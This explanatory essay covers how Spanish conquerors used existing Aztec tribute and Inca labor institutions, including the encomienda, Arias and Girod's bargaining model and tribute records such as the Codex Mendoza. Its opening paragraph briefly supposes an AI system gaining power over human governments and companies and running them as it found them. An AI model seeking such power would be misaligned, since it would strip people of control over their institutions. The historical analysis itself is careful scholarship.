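# How the Spanish took over Aztec tribute and Inca labor systems, and what it suggests about AI and human institutions

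## What the Aztec and Inca states collected, and what the Spanish brought

At the start of the sixteenth century, the two most powerful states in the Americas were the Aztec empire, in central and southern Mexico, and the Inca empire, which followed the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile. Spanish expeditions overthrew the Aztec rulers between 1519 and 1521 and captured the Inca ruler in 1532. Over the following decades, a few thousand Spaniards drew food, silver and labor from millions of people, largely by using the existing local lords, lists of goods owed, and work parties called up in turns. This history has some bearing on AI because an AI system that gained power over human governments and companies might also run them much as it found them. The comparison requires knowing what each empire took from its subjects and who collected it.

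### The Triple Alliance: goods from city-states

The basic political unit of central Mexico was the altepetl, the city-state of the Nahuatl-speaking peoples. According to Berdan (2017), in *Late Postclassic Mesoamerican Trade Networks and Imperial Expansion*, an altepetl had a legitimate ruling dynasty, a sense of its own autonomy (justified or not), control over local land and labor, a founding legend, and a patron god with a temple. Its hereditary ruler held the title of tlatoani. These city-states had existed in the highlands since at least 1200, long before the Aztec empire, and had fought and allied with one another.

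The Aztec empire was a league of three city-states. Around 1430 Tenochtitlan, the island city of the Mexica people, joined with Texcoco and Tlacopan to form the Triple Alliance. Over about ninety years its armies defeated more than 300 city-states, and 38 provinces appear on a surviving tribute list. The Alliance never subdued the Tarascans to the west or the Tlaxcalans to the east, and Tlaxcala later sided with the Spanish.

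The Alliance mostly left a defeated altepetl, or city-state, to run itself, an arrangement historians call indirect rule. According to Berdan, the beaten ruler usually stayed in office as long as he delivered the tribute, did not rebel, and sent soldiers or other services on request. Extravagant feasts and marriages between ruling families bound him to the capital. Officials called calpixque supervised the local kings' tribute collection and, according to the OER Project, a world-history curriculum, punished those who failed to pay. At set times the provinces sent maize and beans, reed mats, wood products, gold dust, tropical feathers, feathered warrior costumes, and turquoise mosaics. Some frontier city-states avoided formal conquest and instead gave "gifts" or fed an Aztec garrison.

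Scholars disagree about whether to call these payments tribute or tax. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith, in Archaeology's *Aztec Itemized Returns*, reserves "tribute" for booty and counts at least 11 kinds of Aztec tax, some levied by the empire and some by the city-state. "Tribute" is still the convenient word, since the Spanish used it for what they collected afterwards. Smith thinks the average person got almost nothing back from imperial taxes, while local land and market taxes paid for the canals and dams everyone relied on. The local taxes probably also mattered more to ordinary households.

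Income estimates also suggest that most of the surplus stayed with local and regional lords and never reached the capital. Alfani and Carballo (2023), in *Income and inequality in the Aztec Empire on the eve of the Spanish conquest*, estimate that the imperial ruling class received about 4.5% of all income and the provincial ruling class 28.4%. The imperial group was far smaller, so each of its members was much richer, but the provincial lords took about six times as much in total. Alfani and Carballo inferred incomes from population density and acknowledge that this took strong assumptions, but the gap is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference.

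The imperial share also varied widely from place to place. Alfani and Carballo estimate that the province of Tepeyacac paid the Alliance 14% of its income, while Tlatelolco, next to the capital, paid only 1.3%. Tepeyacac later joined the Spanish, and Tlatelolco supported the Aztecs to the end.

### The Inca state: labor by turns

The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec empire, and it mainly demanded labor. D'Altroy (2018), in *El régimen fiscal inca*, puts its population at ten to twelve million, of whom about two million were liable for labor. The Incas ruled some societies that had markets and forms of money, but did not base their state finances on either.

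Andean communities already had customs for sharing labor. Members of an ayllu, a kin group, held land in common and owed one another work. A hereditary lord, the kuraka, organized the labor of one or more ayllus. Under the practice of mit'a, households took turns performing duties and went home when their turn ended. Inca rulers used these customs for the state. Covey and Dalton (2025), in *Economies of the Inca World*, relate some colonial writers' account that after conquering a highland province, the Incas designated some fields and herds for the ruler and some for the cult of the sun, alongside those of the communities and their lords. In this account, they then called on the inhabitants to farm and herd for the ruler and the cult, and to mine and build.

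Abad and Maurer (2021), in *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America*, note that mit'a workers mostly farmed state land in their own area, that miners served shifts of about a month, and that for most families only war took men away from the area. Other arrangements were harsher. D'Altroy cites an estimate that the Incas resettled three to five million people, and they also turned thousands of households into yanacona, permanent servants of palaces and temples.

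An Inca governor, usually a close relative of the ruler, headed each large province. The officials under him, called kurakas, were local men. D'Altroy writes that Inca representatives usually confirmed members of the local elite in these posts and replaced those who resisted. In parts of the highlands, the Incas grouped households in decimal units. One kuraka answered for 100 households and another for 1,000, and a province ideally had 10,000. Covey and Dalton compare the kurakas to middle management. Beneath them were men responsible for as few as ten households, who had to persuade their own relatives and neighbors to comply. Specialists kept the accounts on sets of knotted cords called khipu.

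The state owed something in return, at least in form. It supplied tools and food for work away from home, and it held feasts and gave gifts at provincial centers. The University of New Mexico's *The Inca “Imperial” Administrative System* interprets the feasts and gifts as the duties of a state that presented itself as the head of one huge ayllu. Kujala and Danielsbacka (2018), in *Inca and Maya Reciprocity*, argue that the exchange favored the state, which imitated village reciprocity and implied that the two were the same. Even so, the return probably mattered in practice, because a kuraka calling his neighbors to work could at least promise them food, maize beer and a celebration.

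| | Triple Alliance | Inca state |
|---|---|---|
| What was owed | Goods at set times, from maize to gold dust and feathers; soldiers on request | Labor by turns: farming, herding, building, mining, army service |
| Who owed it | Conquered city-states, grouped in provinces | Households, through their ayllu and its kuraka |
| Who collected it | The local ruler, under the supervision of calpixque | Kurakas, under an Inca governor |
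| What the state gave back | Very little to commoners; local rulers kept their office | Food and tools for work away from home; feasts, beer and gifts |

The Aztec tribute and Inca labor systems differed in emphasis. Nobles in each altepetl could also demand limited labor from the peasants under them, and some artisan communities in the Andes met their obligations by producing goods such as cloth, pottery and metalwork.

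### The conquest and the position of the conquerors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521 to a small Spanish force and thousands of native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Andean highlands in 1532, just as Atahualpa was winning an Inca civil war, and captured him at Cajamarca. The Spaniards extorted a ransom in gold and silver, killed him, and occupied the capital, Cuzco, in 1533. A remnant Inca court held out in the mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572.

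The Spanish expeditions were private ventures. Abad and Maurer explain that the Crown was short of cash and did not send a professional army. It loosely licensed military entrepreneurs, who mostly financed their own expeditions and expected a return. The Crown wanted revenue, and it wanted the conquerors to stay and hold the territory. It also had to keep them from growing strong enough to defy it, which was difficult because they were its only force there.

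The Spaniards needed food, labor and income all at once, but they were poorly placed to organize any of it. They were few, they spoke neither Nahuatl nor Quechua, the language of the Inca administration, and they had no way of knowing which family farmed which field or whose turn it was to work. They tended to look for a single lord to deal with in each place, partly because they were used to monarchy and partly because one man was easier to negotiate with than a council.

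The Spanish also had the recent example of Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where settlers had worked the native population in near-slavery and destroyed it. In Mexico and Peru, the Crown's representatives imposed a more regulated form of forced labor. At first they mainly used the encomienda, a royal grant that gave a Spaniard the tribute and labor of a named native community. Abad and Maurer think it took hold relatively smoothly on the mainland partly because it resembled the tribute and labor drafts people there already knew.

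### The population collapse

All of this happened while the population was falling rapidly. Eurasian diseases caused much of the decline, along with war and social disruption. For places such as Mexico and Peru, Abad and Maurer give a range of deaths from one-third to nine-tenths of the pre-contact population, and they note that historians contest the true scale. Writers often give the high figure, a loss of up to 90% over roughly a century, for central Mexico. The scale is uncertain partly because nobody has a reliable count of either empire before the invasion, and a higher estimate of the starting population implies a steeper fall to the same later numbers.

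In the Andes, deaths from disease seem to have begun before the Spaniards arrived. D'Altroy attributes the death of the Inca ruler Huayna Capac to a smallpox epidemic that spread ahead of them. A war between his sons followed.

Depopulation affects nearly every other part of this history. If a town owes the same hundred loads of maize after half its households have died, each surviving household owes twice as much, though nobody has changed the rule. Depopulation also makes causes hard to separate, because when a community failed to send its quota of workers, the arrangement might have broken down, or the people it depended on might have died.

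### The imperial tier and the local tier

Both empires had two tiers of government, and the conquest affected the two tiers very differently. The imperial tier was the ruler and his court, the governors or calpixque who represented him in the provinces, and the state religion. The local tier was the altepetl with its tlatoani in Mexico, and the ayllu with its kuraka in the Andes. Local officials lived among the people who did the work and grew the crops, and their authority was often older than the empire's.

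The imperial tier did not last long, most visibly in Peru. D'Altroy reports that the Inca administrative structure and the religion of the sun disappeared rapidly, and that people abandoned most of the state's provincial installations in the first years after 1532. The local tier was more durable, and it would have been the hardest part for a small group of foreigners to build.

Earlier conquerors in both regions had also kept the lower tier of a defeated state. The Mexica had learned their methods of collecting tribute from Azcapotzalco, the city that dominated the Basin of Mexico until they and their allies overthrew it. When the Incas conquered the Chimú empire, on the north coast of Peru, they seem mainly to have dismantled the top layer of its government, and they built very little there themselves. Many communities had therefore already changed overlords at least once in the century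 or so before they came under Spanish rule.

Scholars dispute how much the Spanish inherited. Influential work in the social sciences treats Latin America's extractive institutions as a European import. Alfani and Carballo object that this ignores what was there before. They estimate that the richest 1% of the Aztec empire's population already received 41.8% of its income, and they argue that existing ways of extracting goods and labor made it easier for the Spaniards to introduce their own. They also call the conquest, and the demographic crisis after it, a radical break. Both claims can be true, because a society can be as unequal after a conquest as before it even if the institutions that produce the inequality have changed completely.

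We therefore need to ask of each institution which parts the Spanish kept, which they changed, and which were lost. The answers can differ within a single office. A kuraka might keep his title and still call out the same families for work, but for a new purpose and without the feast that used to follow. Some parts were lost without anyone deciding to abolish them. Once the Inca state was gone, no one was left to meet its obligations to its workers.

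## The encomienda: grants of existing communities to conquerors

The encomienda was the first device the Spanish used to draw income from whole native communities on the mainland. Its holder, the encomendero, had a right to a community's tribute and labor but not to its land, and he could not sell its people or move them elsewhere. The legal form came from Spain, but in Mexico and Peru it relied mostly on tribute and labor systems that already existed.

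### From Spain to the Caribbean

The Christian kingdoms of medieval Spain developed the encomienda during the Reconquista, their centuries-long war against the Muslim states of the Iberian peninsula. According to Abad and Maurer, monarchs temporarily granted territory to the heads of the military orders that led the fighting. The holder governed and defended the territory and kept a share of the revenues and services due to the Crown. In newly occupied districts he could also collect tribute from non-Christians, in goods, cash or labor. The word means roughly "trusteeship", since the king entrusted people to the holder. In principle the grant lasted one lifetime, but amid constant warfare kings generally let families keep it.

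In the Americas, the encomienda still gave its holder trusteeship over people and the right to their tribute, but it no longer included land. The encomendero had to protect the people in his charge and have them taught the Catholic faith, and he needed explicit royal approval to pass them on to his heirs.

The Spanish first tried this version on Hispaniola. Abad and Maurer date its formal introduction to 1497, although many accounts credit Nicolás de Ovando, who governed the island from 1502. Columbus wrote that the islanders were the wealth of Hispaniola, because they farmed the land, fed the Christians and dug the gold. The encomienda there soon turned into outright servitude. After clergy protested, the Crown issued the Laws of Burgos in 1512, which kept the encomienda but restricted the encomenderos' rights and spelled out their obligations. The laws did not protect the people they covered.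 Estimates of the island's population in 1492 range from 100,000 to a million, and by 1514 only about 32,000 people were left. Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on forced labor in the gold mines and how much on disease.

In Nicaragua the Spanish did use a native institution, a limited form of slavery, and the result was also disastrous because they wanted as many slaves as they could get. Two kingdoms there enslaved mostly war captives and people punished for offenses such as theft. In 1526 Spaniards persuaded the kingdoms' rulers to sell them captives, whom they shipped to Panama to build roads. According to Abad and Maurer, ship manifests point to more than 99,000 people shipped between 1530 and 1536. The Crown banned the direct enslavement of Indians in 1530 but still allowed Spaniards to buy slaves from native authorities, so the local custom gave the traders legal cover.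 In 1542 it banned native slavery altogether. A survey made soon after a new governor took office in 1548 found only 11,343 tributary households in Nicaragua.

### The grants in Mexico and Peru

Cortés had seen the atrocities in the Caribbean and at first opposed granting encomiendas in Mexico, but he soon gave in to his soldiers' demands for them. Abad and Maurer report that he later became a fervent defender of encomiendas, which he considered the key to holding the territory. He wanted them to be private and perpetual. He also opposed a separate royal tribute in kind, arguing that it would add to the burden on the native population. This argument also served the interests of the encomenderos, who would otherwise have had to share what a community could produce with the king.

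A few grants went to members of the old ruling family. Cortés gave extensive encomiendas, in perpetuity, to two daughters of Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler when the Spaniards arrived. Some heirs of the imperial rulers could therefore still live on tribute after the empire fell, if they held it under a Spanish title.

Pizarro copied Cortés, with the Crown's approval. He made his first grants in 1532, before he had met Atahualpa. They went to about 40 aged or injured soldiers whom he left as a rear guard at Piura, near the north coast. Each of the 168 men who fought at Cajamarca had a right to an encomienda, and so did about 200 men who arrived soon afterwards under Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro. The leaders took the richest encomiendas for themselves. Later arrivals had no automatic claim, although many received grants. At first, a Peruvian encomienda was to last two generations.

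A grant assigned the encomendero a number of people from a specific community, but the community's own lord had to choose who would work on a given day and send them. The obligation fell on healthy men between 18 and 50, except the lords and their eldest sons. At first, encomenderos set the form and amount of the tribute themselves.

Under this arrangement, the encomendero needed to know very little. In Peru he usually lived in a Spanish city, hired a steward for a share of the profits, often about 20 percent, and visited his encomienda only occasionally. Apart from his house servants, he had little contact with the people who supported him. The community's lord knew which households had an able-bodied man and whose turn it was to work, and could get them to come, so the value of the grant depended heavily on the lord's authority. A Spaniard who received a community without a functioning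 lord had a legal claim to labor but no easy way to collect it.

This gave the Spanish a reason to keep each polity whole, but they also had many men to reward, and dividing a large polity could satisfy several of them. The sizes of the Peruvian grants suggest the level at which the Spanish divided polities. In 1550 the average encomienda had 673 tributaries. The population had already fallen steeply, so an Inca unit of 1,000 households might have contained far fewer by then. Even so, an average encomienda could match the following of a middling kuraka but hardly an Inca province. Sizes also varied widely. Abad and Maurer sort the encomiendas of 1570 and 1600 into classes that run from under 100 tributaries to nearly 6,000.

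Splitting a polity among several Spaniards would have especially weakened its senior lord. He had to satisfy more than one encomendero, and each of the lesser lords under him gained a Spanish patron and a reason to stop obeying him. Local collection of tribute and labor could survive this, because the lesser lords still knew their own people. Tasks that required many communities to cooperate would have become harder to organize.

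### Rewarding the conquerors without losing control of them

Abad and Maurer explain the encomienda as the Crown's attempt to reward the conquerors, obtain labor, and keep the settlers from growing too strong. These aims conflicted, because anything that made an encomienda more attractive to a conqueror, such as the right to leave it to his children, also made him more dangerous to the king.

They describe the empire as a "natural state", a term from the economists and political scientists North, Wallis and Weingast, in which the ruler has no monopoly on violence. Such a ruler has to give armed elites enough income to keep order for him, but not enough power to replace him.

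The encomienda met the first two needs at almost no cost to the royal treasury, because the native community paid. The conqueror received his income in the Americas, which gave him a reason to stay, and in Peru he had to live near his encomienda and fight when called upon. Garfias and Sellars, in work on Mexico's later shift to direct rule, describe the Crown as giving up rights to taxes and labor in exchange for control over conquered territory. According to Abad and Maurer, forced encomienda labor built roads, housed and fed the settlers, and worked the early mines.

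The protection against settlers becoming too powerful was weaker. The Crown withheld land and restricted inheritance, but it had to rely on the encomenderos to enforce those limits. When it tried to abolish inheritance in 1542, it set off a violent conflict in Peru.

According to Abad and Maurer, the Spanish solved the three-way problem by transplanting Iberian institutions (chiefly the encomienda), repurposing native ones (chiefly the Andean labor draft), and importing enslaved Africans. All three solutions involved forced labor.

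In practice the first two overlapped. Abad and Maurer themselves note that in Mexico the Spanish took over existing labor obligations under the name of the encomienda. An encomendero in central Mexico held a title that a medieval Castilian would have recognized, and he collected on it through duties people already owed to their own nobles. The institution can therefore look imported or inherited, depending on whether one looks only at its legal form or at how encomenderos got their workers.

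African slavery was an expensive alternative to native labor. In the early seventeenth century, an adult male slave in Mexico cost roughly three to five years of a laborer's wages. Even so, New Spain, the colony centered on Mexico, received around 40 percent of all the Africans shipped to Spanish America in the first century after the conquest. Many of them went to coastal regions where the Spanish had taken over a working labor system before the native population that supplied it collapsed.

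### Did the Spanish use what they found?

According to Abad and Maurer, whether forced labor is profitable depends on how scarce labor is, what alternatives workers have, and how cheaply an employer can obtain and control them. Economists disagree about the effect of scarcity, which raises wages and so makes coercion more profitable, but also gives workers more places to run to. Native lords who already ran labor drafts would have lowered the cost of obtaining and controlling workers. If that saving mattered, we would expect the Spanish to have forced native people to work mainly in places where such lords existed.

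Arias and Girod (2014), in *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions*, tested this idea with data on 439 territories across the Americas. They found that colonists used local forced labor where a native administration was already coercing labor, and foreign forced labor, such as African slavery, where native labor was not already organized and there were natural resources to exploit.

Two drafts with the same title, Arias and Girod (2011) and Arias and Girod (2012), set out the reasoning in different ways. The 2012 version imagines a colonist who meets a native leader. Call the output with the leader's help *f₁*, the output if the colonist removes him and tries to command the workers directly *f₀*, and whatever the leader would have if he walked away *u*. The two bargain, and each gets what he could have had alone plus half of the gain from cooperating. The colonist's share is then

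½(*f₁* + *f₀* − *u*).

The colonist could instead build a new labor system at cost *c* and keep its whole output, *g*. He leaves the native system in place as long as the share he gets by bargaining is at least *g* − *c*.

As an invented example, suppose *u* is zero and a highly organized society produces 100 with its lord and 80 without him. The colonist gets 90. A loosely organized society produces 40 with its headman and 10 without him, so the colonist gets 25. If a slave plantation would bring in 20 after costs, he keeps both native systems. If the land suits sugar and a plantation would bring in 60, he replaces only the loosely organized system.

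Oddly, in Arias and Girod's model, a colonist gets more out of a powerful lord because the colonist could manage fairly well without him. Arias and Girod assume that people used to labor drafts and tribute collectors would mostly go on obeying after their lord had gone, whereas a headman who led by persuasion would take his influence with him. That assumption is plausible for a society as a whole, but it probably understates how much individual lords mattered. Kurakas in Peru, for example, were often able to bargain.

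In the 2011 draft, the colonist attacks if talks fail. Arias and Girod assume that he always wins but may not capture the leader. They argue that leaders of highly organized, settled societies found it harder to escape, had more to lose, and so handed over more. The draft also predicts that colonists would settle such territories sooner, a prediction missing from the 2012 version. Both models imply that colonists kept strong native hierarchies, so the data can support that conclusion without showing whether the lords cooperated because they were replaceable or because they were afraid.

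The data also changed between versions, from 454 territories in the 2011 draft to 444 in the 2012 draft and 439 in the published article. The 2011 draft discussed timber, cotton and livestock alongside minerals and sugar, while the 2012 draft counted only minerals, sugar and tobacco. The detailed results below come from the 2012 draft, so the exact figures may not match the published ones.

A "territory" in this dataset is the largest subdivision of a present-day country, such as a Mexican state or a Bolivian department. Arias and Girod scored each one on the native institutions that existed fifty years before the first European expedition reached it. A territory counted as highly hierarchical if it had both rotating labor drafts and regular tribute paid to an outside authority, low if it had neither institutions that could mobilize labor nor systematic tribute, and medium otherwise. They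 also recorded which kinds of labor were present fifty years after colonists settled. "Assigned labor" means work that native people were forced to do for colonists, by officials or through grants, and it includes the encomienda.

| Native hierarchy before contact | Territories with free labor | Territories with assigned labor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 33% |
| Medium | 45% | 59% |
| High | 12% | 88% |

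The pattern remained after Arias and Girod adjusted for resources, altitude, rainfall, latitude and distance from a port. Moving from low to high hierarchy raised the probability of assigned labor by 37 percentage points and lowered the probability of free labor by 40. Hierarchy alone had no clear effect on African slavery. Sugar raised the probability of slavery by 33 points, tobacco by 24 and minerals by 13. Valuable resources went with much more slavery where native hierarchy was low or medium, but made no significant difference where it was high. The main results also held when they adjusted for the colonizing power and the decade it arrived.

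### The Caribbean and the northern frontier

The regional histories mostly fit this pattern. In central Mexico and highland Peru, the Spanish found settled farmers, lords and labor drafts, and the encomienda spread quickly. On the Caribbean islands, according to Arias and Girod, leaders of the Arawak peoples could organize communal labor for religious or military purposes, but their authority was largely personal. The Spanish there had much less existing organization on which to build the encomienda.

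Hispaniola is still an imperfect comparison, because the Spanish reached Mexico a generation later and regulated forced labor more closely there. The mainland also had far more people, so a community could lose much of its population and still have a lord and a workforce. Better native institutions, better Spanish rules and a larger population could each explain why the encomienda lasted longer on the mainland, and comparing these cases does not show how much each factor mattered.

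Enslaved Africans did not immediately replace the missing native workforce in the Spanish Caribbean either. Between 1521 and 1750, only about 3 percent of the Africans shipped to the Americas went to Cuba, Puerto Rico and Santo Domingo. Slavery expanded greatly there later, with sugar. This supports Arias and Girod's claim that the absence of a native workforce led to slavery only where slaves could produce something profitable.

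An encomienda was worth little without a lord who could call people to work, as the Spanish found on Mexico's northern frontier. The Chichimecs, as the Spanish called the region's mobile peoples, mostly lived by hunting and gathering. They paid no tribute, had no rotating labor duties, and had no chief strong enough to impose either. They were also formidable fighters. In some areas, rather than collecting tribute, the Spanish had to promise Chichimec leaders food, clothing, land and farming tools to make peace.

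Some encomiendas did exist in the north. In 1664 a governor assigned an encomienda of Concho Indians to a smelter in the mining town of Parral. A Concho chief reported that filling the quota was extremely difficult because his people had fled.

The Spanish found silver around Zacatecas in 1546, in a district with almost no settled population. They could not easily bring in encomienda workers from the south, because encomenderos were reluctant to send people hundreds of miles to somebody else's mine and, when they did, charged at least as much as a free worker earned. The Spanish had inherited obligations between particular people in particular places, and these lost much of their value when the Spanish tried to use them elsewhere.

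Zacatecas therefore had rich minerals and little native hierarchy, the conditions under which Arias and Girod expect African slavery. Enslaved Africans did work there, but around 1600 they made up only about 6 percent of the mining workforce, and wage labor came to dominate. The apparent contradiction arises partly because Arias and Girod record whether a kind of labor was present in a territory but not how many people did it, so a territory with a small number of slaves can receive the same score as one with a whole plantation economy.

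Potosí, the great silver mine in what is now Bolivia, is a difficult case for a different reason. In the 2012 draft, it is an example of a mine in an area of low or medium hierarchy, but the Spanish supplied it with workers drafted from other provinces, where the Inca labor system had been strong. They could use distant institutions if the state was willing to organize transport and punish those who refused. In Mexico, the state never managed this for the northern mines.

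### How far the evidence goes

In the dataset, forced native labor was more common where native labor drafts had existed. The dataset does not record whether native lords stayed in office or supplied the workers, so it is only indirect evidence for the bargain described in the models. Existing drafts evidently helped colonists, but a third of the low-hierarchy territories also had assigned labor, so colonists could sometimes manage without them.

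The number of independent cases is also much smaller than 444. About a fifth of the territories count as highly hierarchical in the 2012 draft's summary table, although its text gives 28 percent. Most of these lay in or near the Aztec and Inca empires and were conquered in a few connected Spanish campaigns. The dozen modern states of central Mexico, for example, share a single conquest. The result may therefore depend a good deal on what happened in those two empires.

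Minerals also raised the probability of assigned labor by 27 percentage points, nearly as much as moving from low to high hierarchy did. Colonists who had found silver had good reason to force people to work, whatever institutions were in place. Arias and Girod adjusted for minerals, so this does not undermine their finding about hierarchy, but native institutions were only one of the reasons for coercion.

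Population density is harder to rule out as an explanation. Highly organized societies were also densely populated, and colonists would have wanted to exploit a dense population however it was governed. Arias and Girod found that density in 1500 made assigned labor more likely, and that controlling for it did not change the effect of hierarchy. However, they had density figures only for whole countries. A single average for Mexico combines the crowded farmland around Tenochtitlan with the nearly empty country around Zacatecas, which hides the contrast needed for the test. Some of the apparent effect of native institutions could therefore come from there being more people to coerce.

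## From Aztec tribute to Spanish tribute

A grant of encomienda named a town and the Spaniard entitled to its tribute, but in the 1520s it seldom fixed how much cloth or maize the town had to deliver. Central Mexico already had detailed tribute schedules, which scribes had painted province by province for the Triple Alliance. By the late 1560s the Spanish had replaced nearly everything on those schedules with a standard charge on each household, in coin and maize. The altepetl, or city-state, collected the tribute before, during and after the change.

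### The tribute lists

Most of what historians know about the tribute goods comes from two painted manuscripts. Native artists made the Matrícula de Tributos either before the conquest or within a few years of it, according to Alfani and Carballo. Nahua artists and Spanish interpreters made the Codex Mendoza together, and its middle part covers much the same tribute. In *The Codex Mendoza* (2022), Gómez Tejada, Domenici and colleagues date the manuscript to between 1542 and 1552. Berdan names an official inquiry of 1554 as a third much-used source. Little else survives, partly because the Spaniards and their allies burned great numbers of older documents, including tax and census records.

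Gómez Tejada finds no evidence for the familiar story that New Spain's first viceroy commissioned the Codex Mendoza for the king. According to a note on its last folio, the manuscript left Mexico within ten days of completion, and it later turned up in France. Colonial officials therefore cannot have used it as their working tribute schedule. But Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier under Cortés, recalled that the conquerors looked in Moctezuma's older tribute books to see which provinces sent gold, cacao and cloth. A Spaniard could learn from such a book which province to ask for these goods, but not which household in a given village owed cloth.

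Getty explains in a museum recording that a symbol at the top left of a tribute page in the Codex Mendoza identifies the province, and symbols below it, along the inner edge, identify its towns. Pictures of the goods fill the rest of the page, with Spanish translations. The Nahuas counted in twenties, so a painter could record a large quantity by adding a few signs to a picture: a flag for 20, a feather-like sign for 400, and a bag for 8,000.

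Coayxtlahuacan, a province in what is now northern Oaxaca, had eleven towns on its page. The Bodleian Library's caption on Wikimedia Commons (2015) gives these quantities:

| When due | Goods |
|---|---|
| Every six months | 400 mantas (lengths of cloth, worn as cloaks) in each of three designs: richly quilted, striped in red and white, and striped in black and white; 400 loincloths; 400 sets of women's clothing, each a tunic and a skirt |
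| Once a year | 2 warrior costumes with shields; 2 strings of greenstone beads; 800 handfuls of quetzal feathers; 40 bags of cochineal, a red dye; 20 gourd bowls of fine gold dust; 1 feathered headpiece |

The cloth alone comes to 4,000 pieces a year, counting a tunic and skirt as one. But it is unclear whether "400" meant single cloths or loads, which usually held 20 cloths each. Alfani and Carballo work with loads, which would make the yearly total 80,000. Archaeology reports that one province owed 128,000 textiles, a figure that probably also depends on counting loads. If Coayxtlahuacan had about 176,000 people, the provincial average in Alfani and Carballo's estimates, living in households of five, the tribute was about one cloth a year for every nine households on the low count and more than two per household on the high count. The timing is also uncertain, since Spanish notes on the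 Matrícula list cloth as due every eighty days.

A province's distance partly determined what it sent. Petlacalco, in the Basin of Mexico, owed bins of maize, beans, chia and amaranth. One of the pages on Petlacalco also shows 61 warrior costumes, according to a Bodleian caption reproduced by Bridgeman Images. Tochtepec, in the tropical lowlands toward the Gulf coast, sent cacao, feathers, gold objects and rubber balls. Central Mexico had no pack animals or wheeled transport, so it made sense to demand heavy food from nearby provinces and lighter valuables from distant ones.

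The calpixque, the Alliance's tribute collectors, were at the top of a long chain. Neighborhood officials collected goods from households and passed them to the local ruler, who sent part of them on to the empire. The Alliance rarely built roads or storehouses outside its own core and stationed few administrators in the provinces, so local officials and rulers could collect tribute without the Alliance.

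### How much the Alliance took

To turn cloaks and feathers into a tax rate, one needs to know each province's income, which no surviving Aztec document records. Alfani and Carballo infer it from population density. They used data on 22 regions of the world in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, in which denser populations tended to have higher incomes, and fitted the relationship

ln *y* = 5.83 + 0.198 ln *d*,

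where *y* is yearly income per person in 1990 dollars and *d* is the number of people per square kilometer. They put the empire's population at seven million and its density at 42, which gives an income of about $712. A more detailed calculation brought this down to $690, about 1.7 times the $400 they count as subsistence.

They then divided that income among social classes. They estimated imperial taxes from the tribute records and assumed that slaves and ordinary commoners earned between 0.75 and 1.0 times subsistence. After subtracting these amounts and the incomes of specialists such as merchants, they assigned the rest to the provincial rulers and other nobles. The resulting Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 for one person receiving everything, is 50.4. They also calculated that inequality was 89% of the maximum possible without pushing people below subsistence.

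The nobles' income is thus what remains after subtracting the commoners' income from the total, so it changes whenever an assumption about either changes. For one group of commoners, Alfani and Carballo started with a wage of 12.5 cacao beans a day recorded in 1530. They reduced it because they assumed that wages had risen about 30% after the conquest, as they did in Europe after the Black Death. They also divided the population outside the three capitals evenly among the 38 provinces. If a province had half the average population, its tax burden would have been about twice their estimate.

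*Archaeology can't give social scientists population or GDP* (2026) quotes a response from Michael E. Smith, whose earlier work on Aztec classes was Alfani and Carballo's starting point. Smith objected that their model "is not based on empirical data", and he thinks there are too few data for this kind of analysis. In *A Comment on "Income and Inequality in the Aztec Empire"*, Hammar (2025) reproduced the published results and tested the link between density and income in eleven ways. The results were very similar on average, but the Gini index ranged from 38.8 to 65.6. The low end is about the level Alfani and Carballo cite for the early Roman Empire, and the high end is above the 63.5 they cite for New Spain in 1790.

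It would be unwise to rely on the exact figures, but the estimate that local lords received several times as much as the imperial rulers is probably safer, because counting single cloths instead of loads would shrink the imperial share further. A Spaniard who took over only the empire's claim on a town would have inherited a fairly small part of what its commoners paid. To get more, the Spanish had to press the commoners harder or take some of what the local nobles received, and over the following decades they did both.

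### Tribute without an empire

After Tenochtitlan fell, nobody collected tribute for the Triple Alliance. Households still brought goods to their neighborhood officials, who passed them to the tlatoani, the hereditary ruler, but he now sent a share to an encomendero or, where the Crown kept a town for itself, to royal officials.

In the 1520s the amount of tribute depended on bargaining, often under threat. Spaniards asked first for gold, but they also accepted cloth and cacao, which people across central Mexico already used as money. They soon stopped demanding warrior costumes, because the armies that wore them no longer existed. Many towns kept paying every eighty days, or four of the twenty-day months in the native calendar. Spaniards also wanted things the Alliance had not asked of most provinces, such as daily firewood, fodder for horses and household servants.

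A lawsuit over the town of Huexotzinco shows what these early demands were like. The town, southeast of Mexico City, had often been an enemy of the Mexica and had helped the Spanish defeat them. Cortés then treated the town and its tribute as his own. While he was in Spain in 1529 and 1530, three members of the Audiencia, the high court that governed New Spain, took the tribute for themselves. One was the court's president, Nuño de Guzmán. The Crown had created the court to check Cortés's power, as Smarthistory notes, so the dispute was also a fight between Spanish factions. Cortés sued when he returned, and the Huexotzinca joined him.

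The evidence consists of eight paintings by native scribes and 79 sheets of written testimony in Spanish (Haude and Villafana, 2023, *A Technical Study of the 1531 Huexotzinco Codex*). The paintings record the kinds and amounts of tribute the town gave the judges. The scribes painted them on individual flat sheets, the common format for tribute records, so they were using an old form of bookkeeping to make a claim in a Spanish court.

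The complaints covered labor as well as goods, according to the Mapas Project's *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*, part of an online collection of native manuscripts. Much of what the town supplied was ordinary, including food, cloth and building materials. But one painting shows a banner of the Virgin and Child, made with gold and feathers, which Guzmán required for a military campaign in western Mexico. The same painting shows slaves the town sold to pay for the gold. Featherwork had been a normal form of tribute under the Aztecs, but Guzmán demanded it for a Christian war banner that required more gold than the town had.

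World History Commons reports that in 1538 King Charles ruled against the judges and ordered them to return two-thirds of the tribute they had taken. The ruling was a success for Huexotzinco, but the town had an unusually powerful ally in Cortés, who wanted the same tribute for himself. It also had no tribute schedule from Moctezuma's time to appeal to, since it had not been one of the tributary provinces. The judges' demands were excessive compared with what the town owed Cortés, an obligation less than ten years old.

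### From bargaining to official assessments

In 1531 a second Audiencia, with new judges, began to set each town's tribute in writing. Officials inspected the town or sent someone to do so, heard from its rulers and its encomendero, and entered the amounts and due dates in a register. Encomenderos could no longer legally raise their demands whenever they liked, although many did so anyway.

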